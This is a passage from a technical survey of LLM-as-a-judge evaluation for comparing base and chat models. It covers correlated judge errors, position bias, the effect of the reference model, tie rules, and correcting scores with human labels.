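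Studies with an answer key avoid the problem of noisy votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges with reference labels on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. Their main panel consisted of five small open-weight models, each with two different prompts, which gave ten judges. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.206. The number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information is

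n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, even though the models come from three different companies. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

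Wrong labels could inflate that second correlation. Hossain and colleagues checked this for the ten-judge panel by flipping up to 10% of the labels, which raised the correlation only to 0.226. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference. For judges that are right 92% of the time, bad labels could account for much of the apparent error. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the judges otherwise erred independently, the correlation would be about 0.56. The weak judges' errors were only slightly correlated with the strong judges' errors (0.07), which suggests that fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong. The true correlation between the strong judges' errors is therefore probably positive but lower than reported.

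Researchers who compare two models using several judges risk overstating the evidence if they count every judge's vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the ten judges preferred the better answers. On one category of questions, the result was significant in 79% of samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they treated each answer pair as one observation. On mathematics questions, the two tests almost always agreed. A researcher who adds judges to a base–chat comparison should still calculate the error margin from the number of questions.

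A majority vote doesn't reliably beat the best single judge. In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than Haiku's or Flash-Lite's. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that the best single judge outperformed a panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families, the usual remedy for correlated errors, does not by itself make errors independent when the judges share a prompt.

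### Do judges favour models that resemble them?

For base–chat comparisons, the most worrying preference that judges could share is one for chat models as such, because nearly every judge is a chat model. Adding more judges would not remove it. The closest evidence comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own.

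They used 8,707 difficult questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, in two forms. The multiple-choice form measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. In the other form, models answered without seeing the options, and nine chat models judged the answers right or wrong without an answer key. The 39 models they judged include 17 matched pairs.

Goel and colleagues measure the similarity of two models with κ_p, which has the same formula as Scott's π but defines observed and chance agreement differently. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option when each samples from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the same quantity for two unrelated models that give the correct options as much probability on average as the two being compared. A κ_p of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy would produce.

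Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71% and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 67%, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, so Goel and colleagues used a regression to separate the two effects. At equal accuracy, a 0.1 increase in similarity (κ_p) went with a score 4 to 11.5 percentage points higher across the nine judges.

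A likely reason is that a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. If the judge has learned the same falsehood as the model it is grading, it will mark the false answer correct. Goel and colleagues note that their results are correlations and don't establish a cause.

They also found that chat models of similar ability resemble one another more than base models do. For example, κ_p was 0.17 between the chat versions of Falcon3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.04 between their base versions. Goel and colleagues' published results don't establish whether chat-model judges favour chat models, even though the two findings together might suggest it, for several reasons.

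Their regression includes similarity and accuracy but no term for whether a model is base or chat. They compare similarity by model type only for pairs of base models and pairs of chat models. The relevant comparison would be between a chat-model judge's similarity to a base model and its similarity to the matching chat model.

Accuracy is also an imperfect control, because Goel and colleagues measured it on multiple-choice questions, while the judges marked written answers. The chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 did particularly well on written answers, according to a separate panel of judges that had the answer key. A fair judge would therefore give these models higher scores than their multiple-choice accuracy suggests. Five of the nine judges come from the same two families, so some of these deserved higher scores could look like a preference for similar models.

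The similarity measure, κ_p, depends on confidence, which post-training changes. Goel and colleagues found that base models' probabilities were well calibrated and chat models' were overconfident. Suppose a judge answering two-option questions puts all its probability on one option and is right 70% of the time. A chat model that chooses the same options with the same certainty has a κ_p of 1 with this judge. A base model that favours the same options but gives each only 70% probability has a κ_p of 0.36. The link between similarity and scores was almost as strong with an older measure that ignores probabilities, so confidence doesn't explain the main result. But the dependence on confidence makes κ_p a poor tool for separating similarity from post-training.

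Goel and colleagues extracted the final answer from each response before judging it, so the judges did not see most of what makes a chat model's answer recognisable, such as a greeting, a numbered list or an offer of further help. The experiment could therefore miss a bias towards the style of chat models, even if that bias is large on AlpacaEval.

The data could support a better test. For each model in the 17 matched pairs, the test would compare the score from a judge without the answer key with the score from the panel that had it. If judges without the key overrated the chat version more than the base version in most pairs, that would be evidence of a preference for chat models, at least on factual questions.

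*Preference Leakage* (Li, 2026) found that judges favour student models trained on data from a model related to the judge. This could favour chat models over base models, because many chat models learn from other chat models' answers during post-training. Vicuna-13B, for example, learned from ChatGPT conversations, and its judge on MT-Bench was GPT-4, also from OpenAI. Some of its lead over LLaMA-13B could therefore come from its resemblance to OpenAI's models. Regrading the same answers with an unrelated judge would give some idea of how much.

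## Changing the order of the answers and the reference model

Han and Kim had their judges compare each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge's preference for the first or second answer could not decide the ranking. Many published comparisons use a single order or don't say which order they used. A pairwise result can also depend on the reference model, whose answers are compared with those of both the base and chat models. Changing the order or the reference model can change the base–chat gap even if the judge, its instructions and the two models' answers stay the same.

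### Swapping two similar answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias using pairs of answers of similar quality. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 first-turn questions twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. The table gives the results as percentages of questions.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured first place | Favoured second place | Unusable output |
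|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

All three judges favoured the first answer, though the reasons they wrote can hide this. In one example, GPT-4 compared two chat models' answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred the first because it was more detailed and covered more topics. After the swap, it preferred the other answer, which now came first, and gave almost the same reason.

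The standard instructions told the judges to avoid position bias. A shorter prompt without that warning lowered GPT-4's consistency only from 65.0% to 62.5%, a difference of two questions. Asking for two scores instead of a verdict lowered consistency to 51.2%. JudgeArena also asks for two scores in one prompt, so its users have good reason to check both orders, although newer judges may respond differently.

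Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% and removed most of its bias toward the answer shown first. But its agreement with people stayed about the same, so the examples did not clearly make it more accurate.

The quality difference between the two models mattered more than any of these prompts. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of questions when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, and on 98.8% (79 of 80) when comparing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B. LLaMA-13B is a base model, so order is unlikely to change the result when an unprompted base model is compared with a good chat model. Order is more likely to matter for prompted base models, because their answers can be about as good as the chat model's.

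### Position bias in newer judges

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six newer judges from the GPT-5.4, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3 families. The judges compared 200 school reading passages for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality. People had already rated all these texts, so the researchers knew how far apart the ratings were in each pair.

Five of the judges gave the same verdict in both orders on 73% to 84% of pairs. The range was 57% to 78% in the quarter of pairs with the closest human ratings, and 84% to 97% in the quarter with the widest rating differences. The smallest Gemma model was far less consistent, at 22% on the passages and 34% on the essays.

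The direction of the bias also depended on the task. When swapping the order changed GPT-5.4 mini's verdict, the model had favoured the first text 97% of the time for reading passages but only 3% for essays. Researchers therefore can't use a judge's bias on one task to correct its results on another.

Brocai and Becker argue that position bias harms rankings less than the consistency figures suggest. In the Bradley–Terry model, a wrong verdict is weaker evidence about two texts' strengths when the texts are nearly equal than when they are very different. Their results fit this. Across the twelve combinations of judge and task, consistency on the most different pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking. On the closest pairs the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance. The smallest Gemma model changed its verdict on 78% of the passage pairs, yet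 its ranking of the passages was almost as good as GPT-5.4 nano's.

This is reassuring for ranking a varied set of systems, but less so for comparing a prompted base model with its chat version, where most of the evidence may come from close pairs. Stronger judges have trouble with close pairs too. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked judges to compare several answers that a single model had written to the same question. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of these difficult cases.

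### A model of position bias

Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 30% of pairs. On the other 70% it judges the content, and there it prefers the chat model 60% of the time. The chat model's win rate is then

- 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72% when its answer comes first, and
- 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% when its answer comes second.

The base–chat gap is +44 points in one order and −16 in the other, so the choice of order decides which model appears better.

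More generally, let b be the share of pairs that the judge decides by position, and c the chat model's win rate on the rest. Averaging the two orders gives

½[b + (1 − b)c] + ½(1 − b)c = ½ + (1 − b)(c − ½).

When the judge decides a pair by position, each model wins once, so the chat model's win rate on these pairs is exactly 50% whatever the quality of the answers. The average over both orders therefore falls on the same side of 50% as its win rate in the content-based verdicts, which removes the reversal. But averaging also multiplies the gap between the models by 1 − b. With b = 30% and c = 60%, the average is 57%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14.

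Zheng and colleagues call a pair a tie if the two verdicts conflict. This rule also gives 57% if each tie counts as half a win. Choosing the order at random, as AlpacaEval 2.0 does, gives 57% on average too. It needs half as many judge calls, but with 800 questions its standard error in this model is about 1.7 points, compared with 1.5 for judging both orders.

A fairly small bias towards the first answer can reverse a narrow lead if the leading model's answer always comes second. If the judge picks the first answer regardless of content on a share b of pairs, and prefers the chat model on a share c of the rest, the chat model wins less than 50% of comparisons in second place when b is greater than 1 − 1/(2c). This threshold is one pair in six when c is 60%, and 44% of pairs when c is 90%. The order of the answers in AI2 Mosaic's pairwise comparisons is unknown. If the prompted base model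 always came first, a judge with no other preference could produce its largest lead by favouring the first answer on 13% of pairs.

Real judges also change some verdicts at random, as Yorke's reruns showed, so not every conflict between the two orders is position bias. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first on 30% of questions and whichever came second on 5%. If random changes favour each position equally often, they account for about 10% of the questions (5% in each direction), and position bias accounts for the other 25%. Running each order more than once would measure random changes and position bias directly.

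### Dropping the inconsistent pairs

Some researchers discard every pair on which the two orders disagree. In the model above, this leaves only the content-based verdicts and gives the chat model 60%. Whether that is better than 57% depends on the discarded pairs:

| Share of discarded pairs on which the chat model's answer is better | True win rate on all pairs | Averaging both orders | Dropping inconsistent pairs |
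|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 57% | 60% |
| 50% | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| 20% | 48% | 57% | 60% |

Dropping pairs works if the dropped pairs are a random sample of all pairs, as in the top row. If the two models do equally well on the dropped pairs, dropping them exaggerates the gap. In the bottom row, the base model is better overall, but both methods put the chat model ahead. The agreement between the methods doesn't show that they are right, because under this model's assumptions they always pick the same winner.

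The discarded pairs are probably not a random sample, because position bias is most common when two answers are close in quality and also varies with the type of question. Zheng and colleagues found consistent verdicts on 86% of coding and mathematics comparisons and 78% of extraction comparisons, but on only 42% in writing, 44% in science and 36% in the humanities. If a benchmark had equal numbers of comparisons from each of their eight categories, dropping inconsistent pairs would raise the combined share of coding, mathematics and extraction from 37.5% to 48%.

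Llama-3-70B's chat version had its largest leads over the prompted base model on MT-Bench in those three categories, so dropping the inconsistent pairs would probably exaggerate the chat version's lead. Restoring each category's original weight would remove this part of the distortion, but the closest pairs within each category would still be missing.

### Three ways to count a tie

If the judge sees each pair in both orders in the 30% example, the chat model wins 42% of pairs, the base model wins 28%, and 30% are ties. A researcher could accurately report that the chat model won 42% of all pairs, had a win rate of 57% with ties counted as half a win, or won 60% of the pairs that weren't ties. Someone who reads only "42%" might assume that the chat model lost.

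In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) show how much the tie rule can matter in practice. They collected over a million judgments from six judges on benchmarks where one answer in each pair is known to be better. They combined many wordings of the judging prompt with both answer orders and repeated the calls to separate the effects of wording, order and chance.

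In one experiment, the researchers lowered the temperature of the judge Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0. Repeated calls then almost always agreed, but the estimated effect of answer order more than tripled. To measure the effect on final decisions, they took four votes on each pair, using two wordings, each with the answers in both orders. The table shows how the lower temperature changed the judge's accuracy on 40 pairs, in percentage points, under two rules for handling 2–2 votes.

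| Treatment of a 2–2 vote | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No decision, so not correct | −1.88 | −14.43 to +10.68 |
| Choose by a fair coin | +7.97 | −0.87 to +16.81 |

The two estimates come from the same votes but differ by 9.84 points. Lowering the temperature raised the share of ties from 19.06% to 38.75%, and the difference is half of that rise because a fair coin picks the better answer in half of the ties. Neither estimate clearly differs from zero, but the difference between them does, with an interval of 1.68 to 18.01 points. The coin rule's gain of 7.97 points is probably too high, since it was only 2.88 points when the researchers combined several collections covering 240 pairs.

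Position bias produced nearly all of these ties. Across five collections at temperature zero, Qwen chose the first answer in all four calls in 905 of 929 tied votes. Each answer came first in two of the calls, so the calls split evenly between the two answers. For another judge, Gemma 4 31B, the share of ties rose by less than one point, and the tie rule changed the estimate by 0.47 points.

Feng and colleagues also describe a case in which more position bias makes a judge look more stable. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 60% of the time on average and votes four times independently, twice in each order. If the order has no effect, at least three votes are right 47.5% of the time. If the judge is always right in one order and right 20% of the time in the other, the number of correct votes varies less, but at least three are right only 36% of the time. If a fair coin flip settles ties,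 however, the same bias raises accuracy from 64.8% to 68%. Position bias can therefore help or harm the final decisions, depending on the tie rule.

### The gap against a third model

When a benchmark such as AlpacaEval compares a base model and its chat version only with a reference model, and not with each other, the gap between their scores depends on how strong the reference model is, even if every judgment is correct.

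Suppose the chat model beats its base model 75% of the time, which is odds of three to one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its odds of beating any third model are also three times the base model's odds:

| Contest | Chat model's win rate | Base model's win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against each other | 75.0% | 25.0% | 50.0 |
| Against a model halfway between them | 63.4% | 36.6% | 26.8 |
| Against a model that the base model beats 90% of the time | 96.4% | 90.0% | 6.4 |
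| Against a model that the base model beats 2% of the time | 5.8% | 2.0% | 3.8 |

The difference in strength is the same in every row. A researcher could in principle recover it by converting the win rates to odds, but the estimate is imprecise when the opponent is very strong. On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a win rate of 2% is only 16 wins. If the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of three would run from about 1.7 to 5.3.

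A third model can also reverse the gap. As an invented example, suppose a judge ranks three models' answers to each of 100 questions and never contradicts itself:

| Questions | Best answer | Middle | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Reference model | Chat model | Base model |
| 20 | Reference model | Base model | Chat model |
| 10 | Base model | Reference model | Chat model |
| 5 | Chat model | Reference model | Base model |

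The chat model beats the base model on 70 questions, a gap of +40 points. But the base model beats the reference model on 10 questions and the chat model beats it on 5, a gap of −5 points. This could happen if the chat model is usually a little better but refuses some requests that the base model handles very well. The reference model beats both models on the other 85 questions, so the indirect comparison shows no difference between them there.

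Similarly, in Zheng and colleagues' results, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had nearly the same average win rate against all the other models in mathematics (66.1% and 63.8%) and coding (56.3% and 55.0%). But in direct comparisons and single-answer grading, GPT-4 was clearly better in both.

### Verdicts that form a cycle

A judge's verdicts can also be inconsistent across pairs of answers. They are non-transitive if, for example, the judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking fits all three verdicts, so whether A looks better or worse than B depends on whether a researcher compares them directly or through C.

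Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for non-transitive verdicts among 20 chat models on AlpacaEval. In four trios of models, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when all three models were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23%. Most of these cases involved a near-tie, such as A matching B and B matching C while A beats C. When they stopped treating near-ties as ties, the rates fell below 3% for both judges. Brocai and Becker also found that nearly all non-transitive trios involved ties, and they reported full cycles in 0.0% of trios for every judge.

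Position bias is one cause of non-transitive verdicts. Most of GPT-4 Turbo's non-transitive cases came from instructions on which at least one verdict changed with the order of the answers. Xu and colleagues found no cycle in the models' overall win rates when they used both orders and called the judge twice for each order. When they called it once with a random order, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

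Reducing position bias does not always reduce non-transitivity. In one trio, asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason in writing before its verdict raised the share of verdicts unaffected by answer order from about 60% to 71%, but it also raised the number of non-transitive instructions from 68 to 153 out of 805.

Full cycles were rare, but changing the reference model still changed the rankings considerably. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models once against each possible reference model. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on 61% of places on average. They attribute these changes to non-transitive judging, but the invented example above shows that a ranking can change with the reference model even if the judge is consistent on every question. Some models may also have swapped places because they were too close to distinguish with 805 instructions.

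Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model faces every other and a Bradley–Terry model combines the results. The ranking then no longer depends on a single opponent, and it came slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's. With length control, Kendall's tau rose from 0.82 to 0.86. For 20 models, that means 13 of 190 pairs are in a different order from Chatbot Arena's, instead of 17. Length control made a larger difference, reducing the number from 35 to 17 in the ordinary AlpacaEval ranking. A round robin averages over the judge's intransitive verdicts but doesn't remove them, and the ranking can still change if different models enter the tournament.

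### Choosing an opponent

If a single reference model is necessary, a middling one seems to work best. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used each of 22 models as the reference on Arena-Hard. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the tau between each resulting ranking and the ranking from all possible pairs ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. The worst reference was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every opponent on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not help to rank the other models.

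The paper concludes that the reference model matters about as much as the judge. When every pair of models met directly, the five judges' rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.33 to 0.51, a range of 0.18. For a single judge, the correlations with the best and worst reference models differed by 0.18 to 0.31. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the reference model a little, because the best and worst of 22 reference models will tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges. But it is good evidence that researchers should choose the reference model with some care.

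Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparisons whenever there are three or fewer models. Comparing a base model directly with its chat version takes half as many comparisons as comparing each with an outside model, and it answers the question more directly. They calculate that detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power takes 617 comparisons that separate the two models. AlpacaEval's 805 instructions would therefore be enough for a direct comparison if no more than 23% of the results were ties. If o3 were the reference model, about 1,370 prompts would be needed.

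By this standard, AlpacaEval 2.0's GPT-4 Turbo is a poor reference model for small base models, which rarely beat it.

### Judging answers together or separately

Single-answer grading avoids both problems. Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's single-answer scores into wins and ties, and the results matched its pairwise verdicts on 70% of first-turn comparisons. When GPT-4 picked a winner in both formats, it picked the same one 97% of the time.

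These figures imply that GPT-4 picked opposite winners in the two formats on only about 20 of 1,138 comparisons. On roughly 320, it picked a winner in one format and declared a tie in the other. Changing the grading format is thus more likely to change the size of the gap between two models than which one is ahead, at least with models as different as those six. When GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, they agreed equally often in the two formats. Including ties, they agreed 66% of the time for pairwise comparison and 60% for single-answer grading.

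Pairwise comparison and single-answer scoring differ more when the answers differ mainly in tone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) told a language model to rewrite the MT-Bench answers that a judge had favored less so that they sounded more assertive, elaborate or agreeable, without changing any facts. Across four judges, the rewrites reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on single-answer scores.

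When two answers followed the same formatting instructions equally well, judges who scored each answer separately gave them tied scores in 85% to 93% of cases. The same judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, although the pairwise prompt allowed ties and told them to consider only the formatting.

Separate scores may change less often simply because they are less sensitive. Tripathi and colleagues tested this by comparing an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke at least one of them. Pairwise comparison and separate scoring both usually identified the better answer. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply if that answer had broken only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed. So the separate scores were sensitive enough to detect a real fault in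 this test. The MT-Bench result is less certain, because nobody checked whether rewriting had improved the answers in a way readers would value.

The result most relevant to base–chat comparisons involves LLaMA-13B, a base model. When Llama-3.3-70B judged six models' answers in pairs, LLaMA-13B ranked in the bottom three. Tripathi and colleagues then made those three models' answers more assertive, and all three rose considerably in the pairwise ranking. The ranking from single-answer scores, where LLaMA-13B was also in the bottom three, changed less.

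Post-training usually changes a model's tone, so part of a chat model's pairwise lead could come from tone alone. Researchers may want the judge to take tone into account if they are studying which assistant people would prefer. To find out whether post-training improved the content, they could rewrite both models' answers in the same tone and have the judge compare them again.

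## When judge error reverses a gap and how to test for it

Even when a researcher compares two models directly and in both orders, the judge will misjudge some answers. Whether these mistakes shrink the base–chat gap or reverse it depends mainly on whether the judge makes them equally often for both models.

### The condition for a reversal

In correct-or-incorrect grading, suppose a share s of a model's answers is correct. The judge accepts a share TPR of the correct answers (the true positive rate) and a share FPR of the wrong ones (the false positive rate). The model's observed score is then

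observed score = s · TPR + (1 − s) · FPR.

If both rates are the same for the base and chat models, subtracting one score from the other gives

observed gap = (TPR − FPR) · true gap.

Statisticians call TPR − FPR Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. As long as J is positive, the gap shrinks but keeps its sign.

Suppose a base model is right 72% of the time and a chat model 61%, close to the human grades for Mistral-7B on the trivia questions. A judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10 would score them at 71.2% and about 61.9%, reducing the true lead of 11 points to 9.35. The judge's errors move both scores towards 66.7%, the score at which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive this balance point for any judge in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

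Now suppose the judge accepts 45% of the chat model's wrong answers, perhaps because they sound confident, and nothing else changes. The chat model then scores 75.5% and appears to lead by 4.3 points.

More generally, if the base model truly leads by L, the observed gap reverses when

s_chat · (TPR_chat − TPR_base) + (1 − s_chat) · (FPR_chat − FPR_base) > J_base · L.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.0935. If only the FPR differs, the gap reverses when the judge accepts more than about 34% of the wrong chat answers, compared with 10% of the wrong base answers. Llama-3-8B's trivia verdicts on Llama-2-13B imply a difference almost as large as these 24 points, about 22 points, if the judge rejected no correct answers. The judge could also reverse the gap by rejecting correct base answers, for instance because the base model keeps writing after it has answered. This would require a TPR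 below 82% for the base model.

A judge's overall agreement with people is a poor indicator of whether it will reverse a gap. In the reversed example, the judge agrees with the true verdict on 94% of base answers and 79% of chat answers, or 86.5% on average. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge with agreement r can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). To guarantee the order for a gap of 11 points, the judge would need to agree with people on more than 94.5% of each model's answers.

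A judge's error rate can differ between models even if it has no preference for any style. Suppose a judge without an answer key is right on 80 of 100 two-option questions and accepts any answer that matches its own. A model that makes the same mistakes as the judge also gets 80 right, but it scores 100. A better model that gets those 80 and ten more right scores only 90, because the judge rejects the ten additional correct answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that on two-option questions, a judge reverses the ranking of a group of models if each model is right wherever the judge is right.

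In pairwise comparisons, s becomes the share of questions on which people prefer the chat model, and a single pair of error rates is enough for a reversal. Suppose people prefer the chat model on 45% of questions. A judge that agrees with them on 90% of those questions, and on 80% of the ones where they prefer the base model, gives the chat model a win rate of

0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.20 = 51.5%.

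If the judge were right 85% of the time in both cases, the chat model's win rate would be 46.5%, which is on the correct side of 50%.

### A reversal on biology questions

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a reversal of this kind in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which come from different developers and are not a matched pair, answered 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it was accurate and sufficient to reach the right answer. The true scores came from the answer key.

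All numbers in the table are percentages. The acceptance rates come from a random third of the questions and the scores from the rest, so the formula doesn't reproduce the scores exactly.

| Judge | Model | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | True score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 12B | 74.6 | 65.2 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.8 | 60.5 | 71.8 | 82.6 |
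| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 12B | 74.6 | 56.5 | 76.6 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 97.5 | 44.7 | 71.8 | 78.2 |

Gemma 3 was truly ahead by 4.8 points, but the two judges' scores placed it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Both 95% intervals exclude zero. The judges accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's, which is the opposite of the cause in the worked example. A second judge from another company would not have exposed the problem. Gemma 4 31B did not favour the older model from its own family.

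Some of these rejections may not be mistakes. The judges had to assess the reasoning, while the answer key records only the final letter. If Gemma 3 chose the right letter after thin or faulty reasoning, a judge following its instructions would reject the answer. The same mismatch could affect a base–chat comparison, since a chat model usually explains more than a base model.

The judges did better in other subjects, but sometimes only because their errors cancelled. On law questions, Mistral Large overstated both models' scores by about 39 points, yet reported a gap of 2.5 points instead of 2.6. In mathematics, Gemma 3 led by only 0.3 points, but both judges reported a statistically significant lead of about 4 points for Qwen.

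### Correcting the gap with human labels

If people label a sample of the answers, a researcher can estimate the judge's error rates and solve the first formula for s:

corrected score = (observed score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for screening tests. Lee and colleagues apply it to judge models, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). In the worked example, correcting the chat model's 75.5% with the judge's error rates on the chat model's answers gives (75.5 − 45) / (95 − 45) = 61%.

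Applying the base model's error rates would turn the same 75.5% into 77.1%, and the chat model would appear to lead by 5.1 points instead of 4.3. This happens because using one set of rates for both models divides the observed gap by J. This can enlarge the gap but never change its sign, so it cannot correct a reversal.

Lee and colleagues show that researchers can reuse a judge's error rates from one set of answers on another if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. This assumption is risky for base and chat answers because they differ in length, layout and tone, all of which can affect a judge. People should therefore label a sample of answers from each model.

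Separate error rates are necessary but not always enough. The next table gives Fiedler's estimates of Gemma 3's lead in biology, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The true lead was 4.8 points.

| Method | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
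| Each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The intervals in the third row are enormous because J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, and the formula divides by J. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, avoids that division. It starts from the human score on the labelled sample and adjusts it:

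estimate = human score + λ · (judge's score on the other answers − judge's score on the labelled answers).

The weight λ is close to zero when the judge's verdicts barely predict the human ones, and in that case the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In biology, the estimate had the right sign but overstated the lead. Both estimates used the same random third of the questions, so one unrepresentative sample could explain both errors.

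*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true score and the judge's two error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the labelled sample supports. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 9%, or up to 30% when answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence. If mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 40% more labels. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same model, so comparing a base model with a chat model still requires labelled answers from each.

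### How many human labels a judge can save

Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled answers give an interval narrower than 10 points for a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 that accepts 30% of a model's answers. They suggest labelling about ten correct and ten wrong answers first, then labelling more of whichever kind adds more to the uncertainty.

Dorner and colleagues set a limit on how many human labels any such method can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, then even with unlimited judge verdicts, the method needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as would be needed without the judge. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half, so a judge can save at most half the labels, if verdicts are binary, the estimate is unbiased and the labelled answers are a random sample. The proof also assumes that the judge agrees with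 the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

The last assumption fits the case where a new model is at least as capable as its judge. It fails when judging is much easier than answering, such as when the judge has an answer key, or when a strong judge grades a weak model. On MMLU, the saving exceeded one half only when leading models judged Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was below one half for all six models.

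In the worked example, the judge agrees with people more often than either model is right, so larger savings are possible. The judge would save 71% of the human labels for the base model but only 32% for the chat model, whose wrong answers it often accepts. With independent samples and unlimited judge verdicts, detecting the 11-point gap with 80% power would take about 143 labels per model, compared with 285 without a judge. Detecting a 3-point gap with the same error rates would take about 1,900 per model, so many more labels are required for narrow gaps, where human labels are most needed.

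Pairwise comparisons of evenly matched models offer similar savings. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is 2r − 1, where r is the judge's rate of agreement with people. Zheng and colleagues reported 85% agreement for GPT-4, which would save 49% of the labels. Agreement of 75% would save 25%. The 85% figure excludes ties and includes comparisons between very unequal models, so the saving for a prompted base model and its chat version would probably be lower.

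### Estimating judge quality without human labels

Some methods try to do without human labels by learning from several judges at once. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a term to the Bradley–Terry model for how sharply each judge distinguishes between models:

P(judge k prefers model i to model j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k(s_i − s_j))).

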